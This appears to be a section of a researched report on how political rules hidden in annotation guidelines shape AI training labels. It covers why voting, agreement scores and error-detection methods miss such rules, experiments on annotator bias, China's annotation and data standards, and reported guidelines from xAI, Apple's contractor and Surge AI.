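Taking a majority vote among more annotators reduces random errors and makes the prescribed label more common, as long as more than half of annotators follow the rule. If 75% follow it, a majority of three will choose the prescribed label 84% of the time. Voting also removes most of the evidence of dissent if the developer keeps only the majority label. When 95% of annotators follow the rule, a vote among three cuts the share of labels that go against it from 5% to 0.7%.

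The figures for random error are somewhat optimistic because real annotators share backgrounds and find the same items hard, so their mistakes are not fully independent. This makes voting less useful against ordinary error, but it doesn't weaken the clause's effect.

### Why the usual checks pass it

Agreement scores are the simplest check. If 30% of annotators would have chosen A unaided, as in the earlier example, two annotators picked at random would agree only 58% of the time. The clause raises agreement to 90.5%, which a manager would normally take as an improvement.

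Correcting for chance doesn't help much. Suppose the two answers appear on screen in random order and the dataset records which side the annotator picked. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64 for annotators who make random errors and 0.81 for those who obey the clause.

Gold questions are items whose correct answers the project has fixed in advance. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a set of them before starting work. If the answer key follows the guideline, the correct answer about T is A. Suppose a test has 20 gold questions, two of them about T, and a pass mark of 95%. An annotator who marks B on both but gets everything else right scores 90% and fails, while one who follows the clause and makes one careless mistake elsewhere passes. Over time, such a test selects for annotators who obey, so the project partly creates the obedience rate.

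The same thing can happen after hiring. Peters and colleagues trained a model to predict which ratings were errors, so that auditors could check those first. An annotator's past error rate was among the most useful predictors. If a project with the clause used such a system, auditors would give extra scrutiny to an annotator who had marked B before. Under China's written rules for annotation, quality checks apply to whole batches of data, which reviewers can reject.

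Label errors can also be detected automatically, without an answer key. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied a method called confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. The method uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each possible label for examples it wasn't trained on. For each example, it then subtracts the probability of the most likely alternative from the probability of the given label. It flags the examples with the lowest results as possible errors, and the number it flags depends on an estimate of how often each true class receives each wrong label.

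Northcutt and colleagues sent suspect labels to human reviewers, with five reviewers for each label. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of these as errors, which implies that at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets were wrong. This method finds stray mistakes with much less work than checking every label by hand.

A clause defeats the method because a classifier trained on the dataset learns the clause too. If 95% of the comparisons about T favour A, a good classifier will give A a probability of about 0.95. A label that follows the clause then scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and is not flagged, while a label that violates it scores −0.90 and is placed near the top of the list of suspected errors. Human reviewers would therefore never see the labels that follow the clause, though they might well have objected to them.

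Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. For example, annotators are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, whatever the photograph. The clause violates this assumption because it depends on the subject of the question. A stronger classifier may worsen the problem, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did.

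Other methods have much the same weakness. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, reimplemented 18 of them and compared them on nine English datasets. Some look for similar pieces of text with different labels and flag the rarer label. Others train a model on the dataset and flag labels that differ from its predictions. Both approaches find labels that break the dataset's own pattern, and for T the clause has set that pattern. Klie and colleagues assume that no separately cleaned data are available, which is realistic but leaves the methods with nothing outside the dataset to compare it with. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that if the model and the annotators consistently misread the same kind of item, their labels will match and the error can go undetected.

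### What instructions do in experiments

The main experiments on annotators' politics and instructions show how much instructions can change labels even without a clause like the one about T, which none of them tested. This matters to anyone trying to infer a secret rule from the data.

For *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (2022), Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues asked 1,013 Americans to decide which of 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage contained a claim or an argument. They used four guidelines, adapted from earlier research, and four groups of annotators: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each sentence received 16 labels, one for every combination of guideline and group.

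Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how they distributed their labels under the guideline that required only opinionated, claim-like statements. They did differ significantly under each of the other three guidelines, which required annotators to consider whether a sentence supported or opposed the topic. Conservative men in particular accepted more sentences as arguments. Stricter requirements did not explain the pattern of disagreement between groups. Annotator agreement was also low under the guideline without a significant political gap, so the absence of such a gap does not show that a guideline is clear.

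Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues show that a guideline with no political rule can still determine how much annotators' politics affect the labels. A dataset's political lean may come from an ordinary definition and an unbalanced group of annotators.

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, looked for the effects of ideology more directly. They ran an experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States, with 2,000 participants in each. Participants read statements by political parties and said whether the party was in favour, against or taking no stance. Some statements were explicit, such as that immigration should be made more difficult. Others only hinted at a position, such as that many immigrants are crossing the border. Some participants saw the party's name and others saw "X".

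How far a participant's ideology was from the party's had practically no overall effect on whether the participant identified the stance correctly. Nearly everyone identified it correctly when the statement was explicit. When the statement was vague, most people inferred a stance that the words didn't contain, and ideology had small effects whose direction depended on the country and on how the researchers defined a stance. Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideology, but it did reduce mistakes on vague statements by about 15 percentage points in an exploratory analysis.

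Which labels counted as correct depended on how the researchers defined a stance. Under their strict definition, "no stance" was the only correct answer to a vague statement. The lenient definition, which they added after registering their plan, accepted some inferences from context. The results suggest that annotators' own leanings matter less when the text is clear. So if annotators as varied as these gave nearly uniform, one-sided labels on questions with a clear factual answer, ideology alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

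Instructions can also shape data through their examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions that paid workers had written after reading sample questions. On average, 72.7% of the samples in a set of instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote had it too. In a dataset about how long events last, all the samples began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions workers wrote. When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing samples, the dominant patterns became much less common.

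Nobody had told the workers to use these phrases. Similarly, a guideline could have no clause about T but include five worked examples that all resolve territorial disputes in C's favour. Annotators might follow the examples, and a critic searching the guideline for a political rule wouldn't find one. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment concerned question wording, not political judgments.

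Even the screen layout can affect which labels annotators choose. When Eckman and colleagues tested five screen designs for the same task, the share of posts labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labeled hate speech from 27% to 34%. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that annotators were less likely to correct labels apparently pre-filled by an AI system when reporting a mistake meant typing in the right value. A developer could use this to favor A without a written rule, by pre-filling it on every question about T and making it tedious to change.

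### When the annotator is a language model

A language model used as an annotator comes with its own definitions of the labels. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez of Caltech, gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It may count as toxic in an online game, where the rule covers insults between players, but not as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group.

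*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested whether models follow the definition they receive or the one they have already learned. Nine models each labelled 1,000 posts from each of five collections of online posts. They first labelled the posts knowing only the name of the category, then again with the collection's own definition, examples, or both. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the original mistakes, and about 21% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence in the wrong label.

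The researchers also gave the models definitions from other collections. Narrow definitions lowered the share of posts that the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13, so the models partly followed the wrong instructions. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, about the same as with no definition. Casanova and colleagues point out that a model's confidence reflects certainty given its instructions and is little guide to whether those instructions are right.

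This probably means that a model would follow much of a political guideline while keeping some of its own assumptions. For the Swiss model described earlier, a version of Alibaba's Qwen scored answers against a written charter. An older Qwen had the lowest correction rate of the nine models here, with only 27.8% of its mistakes corrected. These results may not carry over to territorial disputes, because the experiment concerned toxicity and all nine models are well behind those of late 2026. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model failed to apply a definition because it misunderstood it or because its safety training conflicted with it.

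Voting works less well when the annotators are models. Three people who each follow a clause 95% of the time at least break it independently, but three runs of one model at its most predictable setting will usually return the same label, so their agreement adds no information beyond a single vote.

### Signs of a rule in the labels

Researchers with the labelled data can still look for a rule, as long as they compare the labels with something other than the dataset's own pattern.

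A rule about one subject should produce unusual labels on that subject and ordinary ones elsewhere. Suppose a dataset contains 40 comparisons about subject T, and annotators choose the one-sided answer 30% of the time in similar disputes. About 12 one-sided choices would be normal. A count of 38 would be nine standard deviations higher, far too many to be accidental errors. Very high agreement on a contested subject also suggests a rule. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement above 90% appeared only in the group with detailed guidelines. However, people also agree on easy questions, so the comparison has to use disputes that are equally contested. A broad rule, such as one favouring answers that support national unity, would affect so many subjects that no single one stood out. The researcher also has to think of checking T.

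The direction of the inaccurate labels also helps distinguish a prescribed label from an annotation error, but only if the sample includes questions on which the evidence favours each side. Suppose the more accurate answer helps C in 50 comparisons and D in another 50. Annotators with a 10% random error rate will choose the less accurate answer about five times in each group. If they are instructed to always choose the answer that helps C, and obey 95% of the time, they will choose the less accurate answer two or three times in the first group and 47 or 48 times in the second.

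Labels that lean towards one side of a political dispute don't by themselves prove that annotators were following a rule, because annotators who sincerely support that side could produce a similar imbalance. Checking for a lean also misses rules that don't favour a side, such as an instruction to reject every answer that takes a position on the topic. When the dispute is purely about values, there is no accurate answer against which to count errors.

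A sudden change in labels when the guidelines are revised suggests a prescribed label. If the share of annotators choosing A jumps from 30% to 95% in the week a new version takes effect, and the same people are labelling similar questions, their existing leanings can't explain the jump. Gradual drift is weaker evidence because it can happen while the instructions stay the same. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to call posts hateful or offensive as they worked through a task with unchanged instructions. A jump could still come from a new screen design, a new contractor or a war over T that began the same week. Comparing T with disputes that the revision didn't address would help to rule out the first two, but not the war. The method fails if the rule was there from the start, or if the published data have no dates.

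The most direct test is to have outsiders relabel a sample without the clause. Ideally, the researcher randomly assigns people to the full guideline or to a copy without the clause, much as Röttger and colleagues assigned their three groups. If the preference for A disappears when the clause is removed, the clause caused it. Someone who doesn't have the guideline can only compare the original labels with those of outsiders working from different instructions, and the outsiders may also differ from the original annotators in their politics. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' results are a reason to recruit several political groups and report each group's labels separately.

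Relabelling can also fail to detect a real rule, because removing the clause will barely change the labels if the outsiders come from C and already prefer A. Even when the labels do change, that doesn't show the rule was wrong, since a rule can correct a false belief.

A small relabelled sample may be enough. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) examines a collection of news text in which annotators had often labelled sports teams as places. The researchers took ten soccer documents with corrected labels and traced a model's mistakes on them back to the training examples that contributed most. This method found the mislabelled teams much better than simpler methods did, but it was slightly worse at finding random labelling errors. Ten relabelled comparisons about T might therefore be enough to find many more like them, but only for someone who already suspects T, as these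 researchers already knew about the sports teams.

Better records would make most of this investigation unnecessary. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators normally don't record which part of a guideline they relied on, so the link between an instruction and a label is lost. It proposes recording the relevant guideline for each item. Anyone with that record could find every comparison decided by the clause about T and have other people judge it again. But a developer that wants to hide a rule has a reason not to keep or publish such a record, and outsiders can then often test only the finished model.

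## China's written standards for training data and annotation

China's central government has published much of what a developer's guideline must contain, so outsiders can read part of the political rule even when the developer keeps its guideline secret. The legal duties come from the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Three national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, turn those duties into procedures, quotas and tests.

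### From legal duties to annotation rules

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research or in-house use. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bars content that other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred.

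Article 8 extends these duties to annotation. When people label data by hand, the provider must write "clear, specific, and feasible" rules that meet the requirements of the Measures, train the annotators and spot-check their work. Those requirements include Article 4, so the provider can't write rules that favor answers Article 4 bars. Article 7 requires providers to make their training data more truthful, accurate and objective. The Measures don't specify whether Article 4 or Article 7 prevails when an accurate statement harms the nation's image.

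Several other articles let the authorities influence training. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for instance by further training. Illegal political output from a live chatbot can therefore lead to new training data. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its annotation rules. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a provider can be prosecuted if there is a crime.

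The government issued the three standards on 25 April 2025:

- GB/T 45654 covers the service as a whole, including tests of the model's output.
- GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning.
- GB/T 45674 covers annotation.

"GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which isn't binding by itself. But according to CSET's translation, the service standard is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a developer that needs to file has a practical reason to follow it. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

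### The annotation standard, in draft and final form

The April 2024 draft of the annotation standard, which CSET translated, divides the work into functional and safety annotation. Functional annotation teaches a model to complete tasks, and the draft's example is a request for information about Beijing before a trip. Safety annotation teaches it to give safer answers, and the example is a question about how to run a red light safely. Whoever organises the work must write separate rules for each kind.

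Annotators must take a course on the rules and typical risks and pass an exam before starting work. They also take periodic retests, and the organiser suspends or removes anyone who fails. Like the gold questions described earlier, these exams favour people who apply the guideline as the organiser interprets it.

An annotator labels an item and a reviewer checks it. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision. A supervisor samples everyone's work. For every correction, the organiser must record the old content, the new content, who produced each and when. This log could contain evidence that reviewers replaced accurate answers with prescribed ones, which an ordinary preference dataset lacks. The log stays with the organiser unless an inspector asks for it.

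In the draft's quality checks, reviewers check only a sample of the functional data, but at least one reviewer must approve every safety entry. If more than 5% of the safety entries fail, the organiser must discard the whole batch.

The final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), keeps most of this procedure but changes some details.

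| Subject | 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functional and safety rules | Required | Required |
| Training and exam before work starts | Required | Required, with laws and regulations added to the exam |
| Roles within one task | Nobody may hold two | Nobody may both annotate and review |
| Share of safety annotation | At least 30% of annotated fine-tuning data | At least 3% of annotated data, as a recommendation |
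| Safety examples per listed risk | No number | At least 200, as a recommendation |
| Safety batch with over 5% failures | Discard | Discard |
| Answers to risky prompts | Safe and reasonable | Must also avoid the risk and guide the user in a positive direction |
| List of risks | Appendix C | Appendix A of GB/T 45654, with the same political items |
| Chinese-made annotation platforms | Preferred | No stated preference |

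The largest change reduces the minimum share of safety items from 30% to 3%, and the final text gives no reason for it. In a dataset of 100,000 annotated items, the minimum falls from 30,000 safety items to 3,000. The final text tells assessors to look at the share but sets no pass mark.

The new minimum of 200 examples per risk matters more for smaller datasets. The list contains 31 risks, so a developer needs 31 × 200 = 6,200 examples if each one counts towards a single risk. That exceeds 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 items. The list also shows that most safety examples need not be political.

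### The political risks on the list

Appendix C of the CSET draft sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Most would look familiar to a developer anywhere: discrimination by sex or age, breach of privacy, defamation, infringement of copyright. The political items are in the first group, which covers violations of "socialist core values" and largely repeats Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Three of its eight items are directly about the state:

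- incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, and harming the image of the state
- incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

At 200 examples each, these three would account for 600 of the 6,200.

None of the three is limited to false statements. "False and harmful information" is a separate item in the same group, so an accurate report of a massacre or a famine could still count as harming the image of the state. Neither version of the annotation standard defines a harmful effect on that image. Under the service standard, providers are expected to write their own procedures and criteria for identifying every risk. Much of the political rule applied in practice must therefore be in company documents, and the worked examples in the published standards don't help to reconstruct it. The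 safety examples in the final annotation standard concern pirated software and perpetual motion machines.

### When the accurate answer is a listed risk

Both versions of the annotation standard require functional answers to be accurate and to contain none of the listed risks, and neither ranks one requirement above the other. Both include geographical information and historical events among the facts to check.

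To see how an annotator might resolve a conflict, suppose that country C adopts the final text word for word. D administers territory T, but C's officials regard saying so as undermining national unity. A prompt in the functional set asks who administers T. The annotator has four options:

- Write "D administers T". This is accurate and useful but contains a listed risk. If a spot check finds it, the organiser must discard the batch.
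- Write "C administers T". This avoids the risk but is false. If a spot check finds the error, someone must annotate the material again.
- Describe T's landscape and population. Every statement may be true, but this deflection fails the requirement to answer the user's question.
- Write no functional answer. Forcing an answer to an unanswerable question counts as a defect, and the annotator could treat this question as one that has no permissible answer.

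The final annotation standard suggests the last option, because it requires functional rules to help annotators recognise risky prompts and avoid writing risky answers. It doesn't say what happens to the prompt next, but the prompt would probably go into the safety set, where the answer must avoid the risk and guide the user positively. Reviewers check that the answer is safe and reasonable, but the clauses on checking safety data contain no general test of factual accuracy, so either a refusal or "T is part of C" could pass.

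One listed risk does concern falsehood. It covers content grossly at odds with scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", which would include instructions for building a perpetual motion machine but would be less likely to include a false claim about topic T that most people in country C believe.

In preference data, the accurate answer can be a negative example. The preferred answer must not contain a listed risk, so "D administers T" can appear only in the rejected answer. According to the final standard, negative examples train a model to produce similar answers less often. An annotator who follows the procedure perfectly would therefore create a label that trains the model to avoid the accurate answer.

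The spot checks also give annotators a reason to avoid borderline subjects. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a large functional batch contain something a reviewer would count as a listed risk, and the reviewer samples 100 entries. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and one is enough to lose the batch. The standard doesn't fix the sample size, so 100 is only an illustration, but a larger sample would make the loss more likely. Oddly, this is stricter than the rule for safety data, where up to 5% of entries can fail before the organiser has to discard everything.

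### Filtering the bulk text

The companion standard on training data is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It applies the same list of risks to unannotated text, except for the last group, which contains two risks. Before collecting from a source, the developer must assess its content, and must not collect from it if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" information. A second check after collection uses the same 5% limit.

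The ceiling applies to whole sources, so it can exclude acceptable articles along with prohibited ones. If an assessor counts 60 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles as harming China's image, the newspaper exceeds the ceiling at 6%, and the developer loses all 1,000 articles, including weather reports and football results.

The developer must then filter everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and must keep lists of sensitive words for text. In a manual sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be free of the listed risks, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be. No known risk may remain in fine-tuning data after filtering. The standard also recommends a "value alignment" check on this data, including annotated examples and answers distilled from other models.

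Developers who use foreign data must combine them with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch, though the standard gives no figure. As CSET explains in a translator's note to the service standard, the Chinese word for "foreign" here also includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule could therefore influence which Chinese-language accounts of Taiwan appear most often in a model's training data, even if every document passes the filter.

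### Keywords, test questions and required refusals

The service standard sets out how to test the finished product. The provider first builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. It must update the library at least once a week.

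The provider also writes three banks of test questions and updates them monthly:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs contain no listed risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

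In samples of 300 questions from each bank, the model has to refuse at least 285 from one and no more than 15 from the other. The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal rates and bank sizes come from an appendix of reference methods.

A model that refused every question about China would fail these tests, because the must-answer bank has to cover the country's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. On sensitive subjects, the standard therefore pushes developers towards models that answer but avoid the listed risks, which in practice probably means selective or prescribed answers. Measuring political constraints in Chinese models only by counting refusals will miss this effect.

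The tests still leave the developer a lot of freedom, because the developer writes the questions. Ball and Hackemann's account of the regulator's demands mentions thousands of prompts that the model must decline, well above the published minimum of 500. Neither number shows which questions are in the question bank. One company might require its model to refuse a question about the Cultural Revolution while another requires an answer, and both could pass.

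### The leaked dataset

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset that contains an instruction for political labelling. China Media Project's *China’s AI Content Dragnet* (2025) credits Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari with finding the dataset. Each article in it comes with the same prompt, which instructs a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to a category. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the collection at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items.

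The leak is good evidence that somebody set up a language model to apply a political guideline at scale, but poor evidence about chatbots. The prompt's stated purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", which means tracking what people write online. Global Voices discusses the dataset directly after describing how Chinese developers train models to censor their own answers, but that doesn't show that anyone trained a chatbot on these articles. The labels could have been used to train a classifier that later filtered a chatbot's training text, but the prompt doesn't establish that either.

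Monitoring systems especially need labelled political text. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay on social media moderation, Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) explains that people who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so the software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. Law doesn't discuss chatbot developers, but they may face a similar shortage when they build classifiers for the listed political risks.

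### A safety baseline and a censorship rule

China officially justifies these rules on grounds of public order and legality. Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists their aims as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. The introduction to the service standard cites new cybersecurity risks and an urgent need for "safety baselines". The annotation standard gives a more technical rationale, that annotation directly affects what a model generates and that incomplete rules, poor staff management or unclear checks can introduce new risks.

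This rationale fits much of the text. Rules against leaking personal data or training on pirated books protect people regardless of their politics, and a common list gives every company the same minimum to meet.

Critics concentrate on the political items. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* places "criticism of the Communist Party’s monopoly on power" among the risks, next to pornography and hate speech. That is an interpretation, since the list has no item called criticism. One could read "incitement to subvert state power" narrowly enough to allow complaints about policy. "Harming the national image" is much harder to read that way, because accurate criticism often harms a country's image, so I think CSET's description is fair.

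The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* concludes that developers must keep data the Party considers politically sensitive out of their training pipelines. The final standard comes close to requiring this for fine-tuning data, but it allows a small amount of such data in bulk text.

Both descriptions can be true. A single list can set a minimum for privacy and also suppress political speech, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both because it means "safety" as well as "security". Whether being legal makes a rule legitimate is a separate question.

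### From the text to a developer's practice

A written rule isn't proof that a particular developer followed it. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the service standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the drafters, so they knew the requirements, but this doesn't show how closely they followed them.

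DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before the final standards appeared and more than nine months before they took effect, so the standards can't explain R1's stock answer about Taiwan. The Interim Measures and the draft annotation standard already existed, and either might have influenced the answer, as might a company rule that went beyond both.

The standards may also matter outside China if China exports annotated data. A foreign buyer of preference data would not see the instructions the annotators followed. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world’s AI knows* describes a blueprint from the National Data Administration that calls for more expert annotation and for university courses in the subject. It also reports that Western analysts worry exported data would spread the Party's influence.

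Reading the guidelines that Chinese developers give their annotators would answer many of these questions. Under the Interim Measures, inspectors can require developers to explain those guidelines, but users can only complain about the service.

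## Company guidelines for annotators, leaked and published

American AI companies usually keep their annotation guidelines private, so outsiders learn about them when a worker talks to a reporter or a contractor leaves a file publicly accessible online. In 2025, journalists described guidelines from xAI, from Apple's contractor TransPerfect, and from Surge AI, which supplies annotators to other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their finished models should handle politics. Annotators may work from more detailed instructions, but these rules are the closest thing the companies publish to political guidelines for annotators.

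### xAI's search for "woke ideology"

In February 2025, Business Insider used onboarding documents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to describe its instructions to the annotators, called "tutors", who train its chatbot Grok. According to CBS News, xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

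Two other instructions in the onboarding documents sound neutral. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not present both sides of a debate as having merit when they don't. To apply the second rule, a tutor has to decide which debates have only one side with merit. A tutor who thinks D's claim to territory T is worthless should reject answer B, which describes both claims. That label would match the one the clause about T prescribes, even though xAI's rule never mentions T.

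The search for "woke ideology" does target one side. Searching for only one kind of fault can tilt a dataset even if every correction is right. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 lean unfairly left and 100 lean unfairly right. If tutors look only for the left-leaning ones and catch 80% of them, 20 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning answers remain. But if 200 had leaned unfairly left and 40 unfairly right, the same search would have left 40 of each. The effect of a one-sided instruction therefore depends on the model's initial balance of unfair answers.

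Musk's defence of Grok resembles that last case. PolitiFact reports that he regards other chatbots as left-leaning and wants Grok to be an alternative, and Built In quotes him promising "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". If he is right about the starting point, a search for left-leaning faults could reduce bias. To be sure of that, a developer would still need to count the faults on both sides and stop searching once the counts were equal.

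Musk has been unusually open about his motives. When Grok relied on Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog that he was suing, he publicly told the chatbot that its sourcing was terrible and that it was "being updated this week", according to Musk Watch. He also asked users of his social network, X, for facts that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". CBS News points out that it is not known whether xAI trained Grok on the replies or checked them first.

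### Apple's guideline before and after March 2025

In September 2025, Politico reported on about 200 people in Barcelona who work for TransPerfect rating answers from Apple's AI. According to 9to5Mac, Politico's reporters compared documents that the annotators had used from 2024 to early 2025 with a version that Apple issued in March 2025. The table combines the changes that MobileSyrup (2025) and the news aggregator Particle News took from Politico's report.

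| Subject | 2024 version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| "Intolerance" | Harmful, with a definition | Passage removed |
| "Systemic racism" | Mentioned | Mention removed |
| Discrimination | Harmful | Still harmful |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies | No "controversial" label reported | "Controversial" |
| Sensitive topics | Shorter list | Longer list, including Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan, vaccines and elections |
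| Donald Trump and his supporters | Fewer references | More references to Trump, and closer attention to answers about his supporters |
| Apple, its executives and its reputation | No separate category reported | Sensitive, in a new category called "Apple Brand Impacts" |

The old definition of intolerance covered discrimination, prejudice and bigotry, and included the statement that intolerance "is characterized by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". In 2024, an annotator could reasonably have applied that wording to an answer arguing that a company should close its diversity programme because promotion ought to depend only on individual performance, and marked the answer harmful. In April 2025, the same annotator would more probably have treated it as one side of a controversy. An answer advising an employer to turn away applicants of a particular race would have been harmful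 under both versions.

Whether Apple added or removed a political constraint by deleting this sentence depends on how one views opposition to diversity programmes. Someone who sees it as a form of prejudice would say the edit stopped annotators from marking down a real harm, while someone who sees it as an ordinary policy opinion would say the 2024 definition was the constraint, because it let annotators penalise one side of a live political argument.

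Calling a subject sensitive is a weaker instruction than the clause about T because it doesn't specify which answer annotators should prefer. If they must then check facts more carefully, answers about Kashmir should improve, but if they must give cautious answers higher ratings, the model may learn to deflect.

The category for Apple gives the company a say in how its product discusses Apple, though the category is not about party politics. OpenAI publicly takes the opposite position. In one example from its rules, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly. The model should write the critique, and OpenAI counts "I cannot criticize the company that created me" as a violation. The summaries of Apple's guideline show only that annotators must handle criticism with special care, not that Apple forbids it.

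Apple and TransPerfect both deny a change of policy. Apple says the work follows its published principles for responsible AI, and TransPerfect says the guidelines went through more than 70 routine updates in the past year. AppleInsider, which considers Politico's article slanted, notes that "policy" was the article's own word and that the companies did not deny revising the guidelines. Politico's account of the edits and the companies' denial can both be accurate, because a company can change how annotators handle answers about diversity programmes without changing its published principles.

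### What two versions prove

A reader with only one version of a guideline has to compare it with an imagined neutral guideline, and people imagine different ones. The phrase "systemic racism" could be a deliberate political choice or a line that a contractor copied from an older template and nobody reread. Two versions from the same company, for the same kind of work, let readers focus on what changed. If a passage appears in the 2024 version but not in the March 2025 version, somebody removed it. Anyone with dated labels could then check whether ratings of answers about diversity programmes shifted when the new version arrived.

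Politico has better evidence than Business Insider on whether a company changed its instructions, but the reason for xAI's instructions is easier to establish than the reason for Apple's because of Musk's public remarks.

The case for a political motive at Apple rests mainly on timing. Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration attacked corporate diversity policies, including Apple's, and the new version of the guidelines followed in March. But seventy updates in a year is about one every five days, so Apple was almost certain to update something soon after the inauguration, whatever it thought of the new president. The two versions Politico compared are also months apart, so the passages could have changed at different times and for different reasons.

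Some of the changes also have a plausible explanation outside American politics, because Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan are sensitive subjects for any company that sells phones around the world.

But frequent updates don't explain the changes in this one. Even if most revisions only corrected typing errors, an executive worried about Washington could have ordered this one. The full series of versions would help show whether the timing was a coincidence, which would be a poor explanation if the passages on intolerance and systemic racism had survived dozens of revisions and then both disappeared in the first one after the inauguration. A message giving the reason for the edit would be stronger evidence. Politico's comparison shows that Apple had a reason to please the administration and that the text changed in a way the administration would like, so a political motive is plausible but unproved.

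### Surge AI's guidelines and list of websites

Surge AI hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and its customers have included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025, the magazine Inc. found Surge's safety guidelines online. Futurism reports that they covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, among other subjects, and that Surge had last updated them in July 2024. Surge took them down after Inc. made contact. A spokesperson said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but if the July 2024 date is right, someone was still maintaining it a year before Inc. found it.

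The reported topics include no rule on parties, elections or territorial disputes. Hate speech comes closest to politics, because annotators have to decide when a harsh opinion about immigration or religion becomes an attack on a group. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed how far detailed instructions can settle that decision. But without the wording of the hate speech clause, there is no good reason to call the Surge guidelines politically slanted in either direction.

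Another Surge document, less obviously political, was a spreadsheet of websites that contractors could or could not use while improving an Anthropic model. Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were on the approved list, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were barred, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. The reason may well have been legal, since both the *Times* and Reddit have fought AI companies over the use of their content. Even a list drawn up without political intent can affect political answers, because a barred newspaper's reporting and editorial leanings will have less influence on the examples contractors write.

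Anthropic said that Surge had made the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that it had not known of it until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a contractor can write a rule that shapes a developer's training data without the developer seeing it. Someone who asks the developer for its guidelines would then get an honest but incomplete answer.

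### OpenAI's published rules on contested topics

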